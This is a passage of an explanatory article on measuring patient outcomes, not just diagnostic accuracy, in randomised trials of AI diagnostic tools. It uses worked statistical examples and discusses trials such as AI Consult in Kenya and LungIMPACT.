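# Measuring long-term patient outcomes in randomised trials of AI diagnostic tools

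## What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

An AI diagnostic tool is software that uses a person's medical data to estimate whether they have a disease or are about to become seriously ill. Developers build most of these tools with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself on many past cases until its answers come close to the known ones. Hospitals, screening programmes and family doctors use them, and researchers have tested a growing number in randomised trials. Most of those trials measured how accurate the diagnosis was or how many cases clinicians found. Few have examined the separate question of whether patients then live longer or spend fewer years ill.

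Colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, is a familiar example from imaging. The software processes the video during the examination and marks on the screen any patch that resembles a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctor decides whether to look closer and remove it. Other tools analyse the electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity that a clinic can record in minutes. The software uses the shape of the trace to estimate the chance that the patient has a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. An ultrasound scan is then needed to confirm the low ejection fraction. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviews studies of this electrocardiogram tool and of one that searches patients' electronic records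 for signs of undiagnosed dementia.

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a 2026 review of randomised trials in heart disease, found that the AI systems' most common output was a probability or a score. Some systems labelled and measured structures on an image, and others sent an alert to a clinician's phone. The output went to care providers in 25 of the trials and to patients in five. In either case, someone has to act on the output before it can affect a patient's health.

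### The accuracy figures

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) explain in their *ESR Essentials* guide for radiologists that neither figure depends on how common the disease is, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups. A patient with a positive result needs a different figure, the positive predictive value. This is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is.

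If 100 out of 10,000 people have the disease, a tool with a specificity of 95% wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, giving 495 false alarms. The table compares two versions of this tool, one with 80% sensitivity and one with 90%.

| Among 10,000 people | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease, flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Have the disease, missed | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy, flagged (false alarms) | 495 | 495 |
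| Healthy, cleared | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.9% | 15.4% |

The better version finds 10 more cases, but only about 15 of every 100 people it flags are ill. If half of the 10,000 had the disease, the same tool would have a positive predictive value of almost 95%. According to Klontzas and colleagues, the studies that companies submit for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of around 50%, mainly to keep the number of participants manageable. Anyone who applies the predictive value from such a study to a screening programme will greatly overestimate the chance that a person with a positive result is ill.

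Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is an even worse guide when a disease is rare. The better version scores just under 95%, but a program that declared all 10,000 people healthy would score 99%.

Most tools produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. Lowering the threshold detects more people who have the disease but also flags more people who don't. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, and the area under the curve summarises it in one number. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Scores assigned at random would give an area of 0.5. The population in the table contains 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs, so an area of 0.90 means that the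 person with the disease has the higher score in 891,000 of them, again counting ties as half.

The area under the curve depends only on how the tool ranks people, so it doesn't show which threshold a hospital has chosen or how many false alarms will follow. Klontzas and colleagues warn that a change in the area has little direct clinical meaning. In the table, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% while keeping specificity at 95% requires a better tool. A hospital that reached 90% sensitivity by lowering the old tool's threshold would have more false alarms. If specificity fell to 90%, they would double to 990.

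### Ten more cases

Suppose the hospital buys the better tool, and ten people who would have gone home with a clear result now get a positive one. Each adds the same amount to the tool's sensitivity, however much the result helps them. One may have a tumour that would have killed her in three years and that surgeons can still remove. Another may have the same disease at a stage where treatment makes no difference, so she only learns of it a year sooner. A third may be someone who would have come back with symptoms within the month, when treatment would have worked just as well. A fourth may have disease that would never have harmed him (overdiagnosis), and a fifth may have a doctor who does not believe the result and orders nothing. Sensitivity would be 90% whether all ten were like the first patient or none were. It also leaves out the 495 people with false alarms, some of whom will go through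 scans and biopsies they did not need.

There is some evidence that the extra cases can be the less serious ones. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, cite a review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI assistance raised the number of polyps doctors detected but did not significantly raise detection of advanced adenomas, the growths of most clinical concern.

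Radiologists faced this problem with each new type of scanner, long before AI. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sets out six levels at which a study can show that an imaging test works. The right-hand column of the table below applies these levels to the heart-trace tool.

| Level | What a study examines | Applied to the heart-trace tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The quality of the images | Whether the recording is clean enough to process |
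| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity of the interpretation | How many people with a low ejection fraction the tool flags, and how many without one |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether the result changes the physician's view of the diagnosis | Whether the family doctor now suspects heart failure |
| 4. Management | Whether the treatment plan changes | Whether the doctor orders an ultrasound scan and prescribes drugs |
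| 5. Patient outcomes | The effect on the patient's health | Whether fewer patients die or go into hospital |
| 6. Society | Costs and benefits to society as a whole | Whether the gain in health justifies paying for the software, the scans and the drugs |

They argued that success at a lower level does not guarantee success at the higher ones, but is necessary for it. A tool that cannot tell the sick from the healthy, for example, will not help anyone through its diagnoses.

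For AI tools, the second level includes two accuracies: that of the software alone, and that of a clinician who sees its output and may ignore it. Of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, 58 compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, and only eight compared AI alone with clinicians. A sensitivity that a developer reports for the software alone is therefore one step further from patient outcomes than the hierarchy suggests.

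### Trials and the outcomes they count

To learn whether a tool affects patients, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A randomised trial provides that comparison by assigning patients at random to care with or without the tool. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, not only in age and severity of illness but also in characteristics nobody recorded. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause.

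A confidence interval shows how much of a trial's result chance could explain. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, 50 die without the tool and 40 die with it. The best estimate is 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28 fewer to about 8 more, so the data are compatible with both a large benefit and a small harm. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same death rates, the interval would shrink to about 4 to 16 fewer deaths per 1,000. The "95%" describes the method. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

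A trial can be large and well run and still count the wrong thing. Trials of AI tools have counted four kinds of outcome:

- **Accuracy outcomes** concern the diagnosis itself, such as the share of polyps that doctors miss.
- **Process outcomes** measure what the health service did. In one trial in the review by Han and colleagues, predictions of which cancer patients were likely to die soon led oncologists to hold more conversations with patients about serious illness. In another, software that picked out people with an irregular heartbeat and a high risk of stroke did not lead to more prescriptions of blood thinners.
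- **Surrogate outcomes** are earlier or easier measures that stand in for something that matters to the patient. The stage of a cancer at diagnosis is one, and so is the time a patient's blood pressure stays within a target range during surgery.
- **Patient outcomes** matter in themselves: survival, illness, disability, quality of life. Some of them, such as pain, only the patient can report.

The categories overlap in places. Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek (2024), in *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems*, count length of hospital stay as relevant to patients, along with death, complications and readmission. But a shorter stay can mean either that the patient recovered faster or that the ward needed the bed. The three researchers do, however, class a diagnosis as information for health professionals, essential for care but distinct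 from a change in the patient's health. In the 1991 hierarchy, accuracy outcomes belong to level 2, process outcomes mostly to levels 3 and 4, and patient outcomes to level 5. Surrogates fall somewhere between process and patient outcomes, and their value depends on how reliably they predict patient outcomes.

### Why a count of cases can mislead

The simplest thing to count in a trial is how many cases clinicians find with and without the tool. In a trial of the heart-trace tool that Jain and colleagues include, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the tool and 1.6% without it, a difference of five diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Such results look like direct evidence that a tool works.

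Wynants, Smits and Van Calster argued in *Demystifying AI in healthcare*, a 2020 editorial in the medical journal BMJ, that a trial comparing clinicians with and without AI support is likely to show more detected cases with support even if the alerts are completely random. An alert makes a clinician look again, which sometimes reveals disease that the first look missed, and it does not usually remove a finding the clinician has already made.

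The earlier example of 10,000 people shows how this could work. With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, clinicians working alone clear 9,425 people, 20 of them wrongly. A machine with no medical knowledge that places alerts on a random tenth of those 9,425 would prompt a second look at about two of the 20 missed patients. If a second look catches half of missed cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, the alerts lead to one more detected case and 47 more false alarms. Alerts on all 9,425 would lead to 10 more detected cases, the same gain as the better tool in the table, but with about 470 extra false alarms. A trial that reports only detected cases would not show those false alarms.

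Sensitivity and specificity figures show that many tools discriminate well, and a second look is worth more in the right place than in the wrong one. But the number of cases found would rise even if alerts were random, so a rise doesn't show that the alerts are accurate. Wynants and colleagues want trials to weigh extra cases against false alarms. AI can also make procedures longer. Among 32 gastroenterology trials that measured procedure time, Han and colleagues found that AI significantly lengthened procedures in 12, significantly shortened them in two, and had no significant effect in 18.

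### What the trials have measured so far

The best-known count of AI trials, a review by Han and colleagues, covers 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. Of these, 70 (81%) had a favourable result on their primary endpoint, the main measure the researchers chose for the trial. That endpoint was diagnostic yield or performance in 46 trials, how well clinicians managed care in 18, patients' behaviour or symptoms in 15, and clinicians' decisions in seven.

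The 81% success rate calls for some caution. Of the trials, 37 were in gastroenterology, and four research groups or companies ran 24 of those. More than 60% of all the trials were single-centre. The median number of patients analysed was 359. If 5% of the patients in a trial of that size died, there would be about 18 deaths across both groups, far too few to detect a plausible effect on survival. Unfavourable results may also have gone unpublished. The reviewers cite a separate search of a trial registry that found 627 trials of AI technology, only nine of which could readily be matched to a publication.

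*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) is the newest count and includes 54 trials from a search up to January 2026. It rated 40 as positive, nine neutral, four mixed and one negative. The total is lower than the earlier one because the inclusion rules differ. The newer review left out studies conducted only in radiology settings with no real-world clinical component, and 22 of its 54 trials tested chatbots and similar programs that coach or monitor patients. The two totals therefore cannot be used to tell whether the field has grown or its results have improved.

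Ceccarelli and colleagues define a clinical outcome as any measure directly related to a patient's health, and they include diagnostic accuracy alongside mortality and quality of life. The figure of 40 out of 54 therefore does not mean that patients did better in 40 trials. They also say the 2024 review found improved clinical outcomes in most trials, although more than half of its primary endpoints concerned diagnostic yield or performance. Readers who take "clinical outcome" in its everyday sense will be misled. The longest follow-up they report is 12 months, which is short for cancer or heart failure.

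Wilhelm and colleagues applied stricter criteria and found much less evidence. They looked for preregistered studies, up to March 2024, that compared AI support with standard care and measured benefits or harms relevant to patients. Of 2,582 records, they kept 18 randomised trials and one cohort study, which follows groups without randomising them. Twelve of the 19 studies reported a benefit. Only four of the trials had a low risk of bias, and only eight of the studies documented adverse events. Most of the systems monitored patients already in hospital or tailored their treatment, and the reviewers classed just one as diagnostic support. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that AI systems demonstrably change what clinicians do, but that there is considerably less evidence that they change what happens to patients.

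### Very high scores, and no patients to follow

AI systems have become good at diagnosis, though their effect on patient outcomes is still in doubt. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses for a case, ask for more information and revise their view as it arrives.

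The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 records of emergency department admissions, each turned into a step-by-step exercise. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that whoever is making the diagnosis chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to an answer. One AI system supplied findings from the original record on request and another marked the final diagnosis, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of the journal cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials averaged 36.1%. On the emergency records, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

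EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study included no specialist teams. A hospital generalist can call in specialists when a patient is difficult to diagnose, so the comparison does not quite match hospital practice. But the result is still strong for level 2 of the hierarchy, because the margins are wide and hold on the more ordinary emergency cases too.

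The study could not measure patient outcomes because it had no patients to follow. Doctors had already treated, or failed to treat, everyone in the records before the software was given the cases, so MAI-DxO's test orders and diagnoses did not affect anyone's care. The researchers estimated what the requested tests would have cost and found the system cheaper than the physicians, but the effect on health remains unknown. The journal cases were also all diagnostic puzzles in which the patient had a disease, so a high score on them does not show how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests.

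Microsoft's next study will involve real patients, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but as described it will again measure accuracy. It will test how well MAI-DxO can triage people in the emergency department's waiting room, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently, EconoTimes reports.

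## How an accurate result can fail to change a patient's care

An accurate result from diagnostic software may not help the patient if any of the steps that should follow it fails. A clinician has to see the result, believe it and change a decision because of it. The health service then has to provide the scan, appointment or operation that the decision requires, and the treatment has to work.

Accurate results from older tests can also fail to change a patient's care. In *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012) describe testing as the start of a five-stage process: someone carries out the test, and a clinician considers the result, weighs it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, chooses a treatment and puts it into effect. The sequence of tests, referrals, decisions and treatments that follows a test result is called the care pathway.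 The five-stage framework draws on a large number of trials that randomised patients to different tests and measured their outcomes after treatment. The researchers warn against using accuracy as a surrogate for patients' health.

A tool's benefit can shrink quickly along the pathway. A tool with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of 100 people who have a disease. Suppose that each of the five steps in the opening paragraph (seeing, believing, deciding, providing, treating) succeeds for 80% of the patients who reach it. About 26 people (80 × 0.8⁵) would then benefit. Raising the tool's sensitivity to 90% would increase that number to between 29 and 30. Raising the success rate of any one of the five steps to 90% instead would have the same effect.

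Clinicians may be quickest to believe an alert about a patient who already looks ill, and they might have treated that patient anyway.

Tests can also affect people without changing any treatment. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues cite a trial in which patients with low back pain who had an X-ray later reported more pain and poorer health than patients who had only a consultation. The patients who had an X-ray may have attributed their pain to harmless abnormalities on the image.

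### Results that clinicians see and don't use

One of the trials in the 2012 framework shows how an accurate result can fail to change what clinicians do. It tested positron emission tomography (PET), which can show where a cancer has spread, in patients with lung cancer referred for surgical staging. The scans identified patients whom an operation could not help because the disease in the middle of the chest was incurable. Yet the share of patients who avoided having their chest opened did not change, because the surgeons still preferred to confirm the scan by operating.

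The other trial added a fast genetic test to the usual analysis of nasal swabs, to tell viral from bacterial chest infections. Patients did not get treatment any sooner, because their physicians were unwilling to rely on the fast test alone and waited for the slower bacterial results.

Faster results did help in a third trial, of patients who had developed pneumonia while on a ventilator. A rapid test of which drugs would kill the bacteria gave definitive results 2.8 days earlier on average, and the patients had fewer days of fever and fewer days on the ventilator.

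### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

AI Consult is a program that checks a clinician's notes while the patient is still in the clinic. Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic records using GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. The program shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. Its users are clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, often without a senior colleague to ask. They can ignore the program's advice.

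In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. This is cluster randomisation, because each officer's patients were assigned as a group rather than individually. If an officer had used the tool for only some patients, what they learned from it might have affected how they treated the others.

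The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which arm each patient was in telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians, also blinded, decided which events counted.

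The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases the reviewers thought the officer's choice about whether to follow it was unjustified. Officers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, since they had met the patient and the reviewers had not. Still, the officers' response to the alerts seems to have been a bigger problem than the quality of the alerts. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but that alone would not make officers act on it.

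The tool did improve the records. The physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and with AI Consult the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't.

These ratings probably overstate the improvement in care, because the reviewers judged what officers had written, and the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record. The researchers found no clear differences between officers with and without the tool in how often they used antibiotics correctly in feverish patients, diagnosed high blood pressure or started treating it, although some of these comparisons involved small numbers.

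Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw failure rates are slightly higher with AI Consult, giving an odds ratio of about 1.08, while the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests lower odds of failure with the tool. Both can be correct because they make different comparisons. The raw rates compare everyone in one arm with everyone in the other. The researchers' statistical model gives each clinic and each officer its own underlying failure rate, so it mostly compares patients treated in similar circumstances.

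An invented example with two clinics shows how the sign of an effect can flip. Clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, and most of clinic A's officers happen to be in the AI arm.

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

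Patients do better with AI in each clinic, but worse with AI when the clinics are combined. The combined result is misleading because three-quarters of the AI patients come from the clinic where failure is common with or without AI.

Patients at the Kenyan clinics were unevenly split between the trial arms. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the control arm, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman than at clinics like Pipeline, the raw comparison was biased against the tool. This is the most likely explanation. Differences between officers may also have contributed, since a few busy officers with many treatment failures can shift a raw rate considerably. Randomising about 100 officers makes such imbalances less likely but can't rule them out.

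The model's estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. A model of this type pulls the estimate for each small clinic towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent and provide weaker support than 14 separate confirmations would.

The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 extends from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure with the tool to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is at the very edge of the range consistent with the data. A reduction of a quarter would fit the results well, and so would no effect. Death or hospital admission, which affected 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, was too rare for a useful comparison in a trial of this size.

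A real benefit might be small or hard to see for several reasons. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, trial co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many conditions in primary care get better without much treatment. In those cases, a better decision can do little to improve the patient's outcome. Other decisions affect patients only later. Someone with untreated high blood pressure, for example, will probably feel no different after 14 days.

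Contamination, the exposure of the control group to the intervention, may also have made the arms more alike. Officers from both arms worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool.

### The earlier study in the same clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that Penda ran with OpenAI just before the trial, and its results look much more favourable at first. The study compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where half of the clinicians at each clinic had access to AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

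When clinicians had the tool, about 55 fewer visits per 1,000 had a diagnostic error and 72 fewer had a treatment error. Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than 40% responded. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference, five patients per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Even if this difference is real, the figures imply about 14 fewer treatment errors for each additional patient who felt better.

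Both studies found better notes with AI Consult but no significant change in patient outcomes, so their results are more similar than their headlines suggest.

The two studies differ in what Penda did to make clinicians use the tool. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many red-alert problems unresolved as those who did not. The software ran silently in the control group, so Penda could count the alerts it would have shown. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers in resolving red alerts. The share of problems left unresolved fell, and the reduction in errors grew. The later trial added no such incentives. A clinic's gains from the same software may depend a good deal on its managers.

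Funding and timing affect how much weight each study deserves. OpenAI funded the 2025 study, took part in its analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The Gates Foundation funded the 2026 trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The trial began only four days after the earlier study ended, so random assignment probably put some officers who had just spent weeks using AI Consult into the control arm. Korom and colleagues found that users triggered fewer red alerts over the weeks, which suggests that they had learned from the tool. If those lessons lasted, the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

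### LungIMPACT and the hours that were saved

Even when clinicians accept a result and act on it at once, the next free appointment may be more than a week away. LungIMPACT, a trial at five NHS trusts (the organisations that run England's public hospitals), tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by changing the order in which staff report chest X-rays.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by primary care. The software, Qure.ai's qXR, marks abnormalities on the image. Earlier studies had found it highly sensitive and specific, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a qualitative study conducted within the trial.

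qXR processed the X-rays in both arms, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks. The researchers randomised days instead of patients. On intervention days, the software alerted the radiology department to suspicious images so that staff could report them first. On the other days, the images waited their usual turn. The trial therefore measured the effect of prioritisation and cannot show whether having AI is better than not having it.

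| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To an urgent lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| To a CT scan, counting only scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

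Only the first difference is statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. When an X-ray looks suspicious, the usual next step is a CT scan, which gives a far more detailed picture. The 53-day figure is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many scans that patients had months later for unrelated reasons.

If every later step had started thirteen hours sooner, the median time to diagnosis would have fallen from 46 days to about 45.5. Even that small gain is easily lost. If the next free CT appointment is on Thursday, the patient will wait until Thursday whether the report is ready on Monday night or Tuesday morning. Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". He listed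 telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting to discuss the case.

The researchers had hoped to save much more than half a day. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), patients on intervention days might wait while staff checked the AI result and then have a CT scan on the same visit. This almost never happened. The NHS's lung cancer pathway recommends a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, ideally on the same day. Across the trial, 88 patients had a same-day scan with prioritisation and 84 without it. Within 72 hours, 241 patients had a scan with prioritisation and 236 without it.

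The result for CT scans is quite precise. With prioritisation, the average time to a scan was 3% shorter, with a confidence interval from 7% shorter to 2% longer. The estimate for time to diagnosis is less certain because only 558 people had lung cancer. Its interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or roughly a week either way. But earlier reports would speed up diagnosis mainly by bringing the CT scan forward, which did not happen.

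### A trial that changed the pathway

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, which used no AI, had a very different result. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) randomised half-day sessions at one London hospital. In the intervention sessions, a specially trained radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left the department. If the X-ray looked suspicious, the radiographer could request a CT scan, which the hospital offered that day. The median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in the intervention sessions and 63 days in the others.

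The median reporting time in the 2022 trial's control sessions was already only one hour. The intervention cut reporting time by about an hour and the wait for a diagnosis by about a month, whereas LungIMPACT cut reporting time by 13 hours without measurably shortening the wait. The 2022 trial probably shortened the wait because patients were still in the building and could have the scan immediately. However, the trial was small, with 49 cancers at a single hospital, and the researchers replaced their planned primary outcome, time to treatment, with time to diagnosis, which they considered easier to date. The true gain could be well below a month.

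By design, LungIMPACT left the rest of the pathway unchanged. If it had also introduced same-day scans on intervention days, the trial could not have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the new arrangements. Its result is good evidence against buying prioritisation software for a service that cannot respond to it. It provides little evidence about a service in which an AI alert leads straight to a radiologist's review and a CT scan before the patient goes home. Woznitza and colleagues suggest a change of this kind, but their trial did not test it.

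The trial also provides some evidence on whether clinicians trust the software. In 53 of the people who turned out to have lung cancer, qXR had marked the X-ray as abnormal and the human report had not. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. But the reporters had good reason to be sceptical of the software. Experts later reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed, and found nothing that needed action in 21,511 of them, about four in five, so a reporter who followed every mark would have sent thousands of people for unnecessary tests. In some of the 53, the software may also have marked something unrelated to the cancer, and the researchers knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had clearly made an error.

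### The treatment has to work

A changed decision helps only if the new decision is better for the patient. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the extreme example of a test with 99% accuracy for a disease with no effective treatment. Even if every clinician believed the result and acted on it within the hour, patients might not live any longer.

For trials that count changes in treatment, *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* recommends that researchers name in advance the changes they expect to benefit patients, instead of counting every change. A tool that led doctors to order more scans and prescribe more drugs would score well on a simple count even if half of those scans and drugs were useless.

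Every step from test result to patient outcome can succeed. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors found more early bladder cancers with a fluorescent technique than under ordinary white light. They treated the additional cancers straight away, and significantly fewer patients had a recurrence. Doctors had an effective treatment ready, and patients didn't need another appointment to find out whether they should have it.

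### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

A result can also change a decision for the worse, and the usual accuracy checks may not reveal it. The risk applies mainly to models that predict a future event, such as death within six months, because what the doctor does next may affect whether the event happens. Detecting a tumour on a scan carries less of this risk, because the doctor's later decisions do not affect whether the tumour was present that day.

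van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model from past records, in which patients with fast-growing tumours died sooner. The hospital therefore stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it would have helped.

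The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. In this example, there are 500 patients with each type of tumour, and treatment helps only the patients whose tumours are fast-growing.

| | Before the model: everyone treated | After the model: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
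| All patients alive at six months | 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A hundred more people die within six months, yet the model's accuracy appears to improve. This is because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and the hospital's response to the prediction made them do worse. The area under the curve here comes from pairing every survivor with every patient who died. Before the change there were 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. In 300 × 300 = 90,000 of them, the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 120,000, both patients had the same type of tumour, and these ties counted as half. The area was therefore (90,000 + 60,000) ÷ 250,000 = 0.60. After the change there are 400 × 600 = 240,000 pairs, of which 120,000 are correct and 100,000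 are ties, so the area is (120,000 + 50,000) ÷ 240,000 = 0.71.

A helpful model can become less accurate when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 500 people have a 20% risk of a heart attack and 500 have a 5% risk, and none of them take preventive drugs. A model that separates the two groups has an area under the curve of 0.67. If doctors treat the high-risk group and halve its risk, 50 people avoid a heart attack. The two groups' risks are now closer, so the area falls to 0.59. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy alone might stop using it, even though its accuracy fell because it had helped prevent heart attacks.

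Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under fairly ordinary conditions, a model can have good accuracy after it enters use and still cause harm. If a treatment helps everyone to some degree and doctors begin to reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the model's area under the curve will stay the same or rise. If the doctors previously treated everyone, each patient who loses the treatment is worse off. The proof covers a deliberately simple situation, with a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. It cannot establish how often this happens in real hospitals.

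Checking calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match the observed frequencies, helps only in part. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict 40% survival for fast-growing tumours when only 20% of those patients now survive, and a careful hospital would notice. In the heart attack example, the model would predict a 20% risk and the hospital would observe 10%. Both models are miscalibrated, although the first leads to more deaths and the second prevents illness. The researchers also show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has had no effect on outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes didn't depend on it.

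This problem could plausibly arise in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model used to decide who is eligible for ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors do not offer ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and people who have had a stem-cell transplant fall into this group. Without ECMO, more of them die, which seems to confirm the prediction. The technology might meanwhile improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer offers them ECMO.

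When a tool for detecting existing disease clears patients, they often have no further test. Nobody then discovers the disease it missed, and the hospital records the patients who have it as correctly cleared.

More accuracy data from the same hospital would not solve this problem, because the records contain only what happened to patients under the new policy. Solving it requires a comparison with similar patients whose doctors did not have the model. One option is to compare outcomes before and after the model's introduction, but other changes in care over the same period can distort the result. In their preprint, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) conclude that the best experiment is a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which clinicians have access to the model. In the radiotherapy example, a large enough trial would find that about 50% of patients survived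 six months without the model and 40% with it, regardless of the area under the curve.

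## Why earlier detection may not mean longer life

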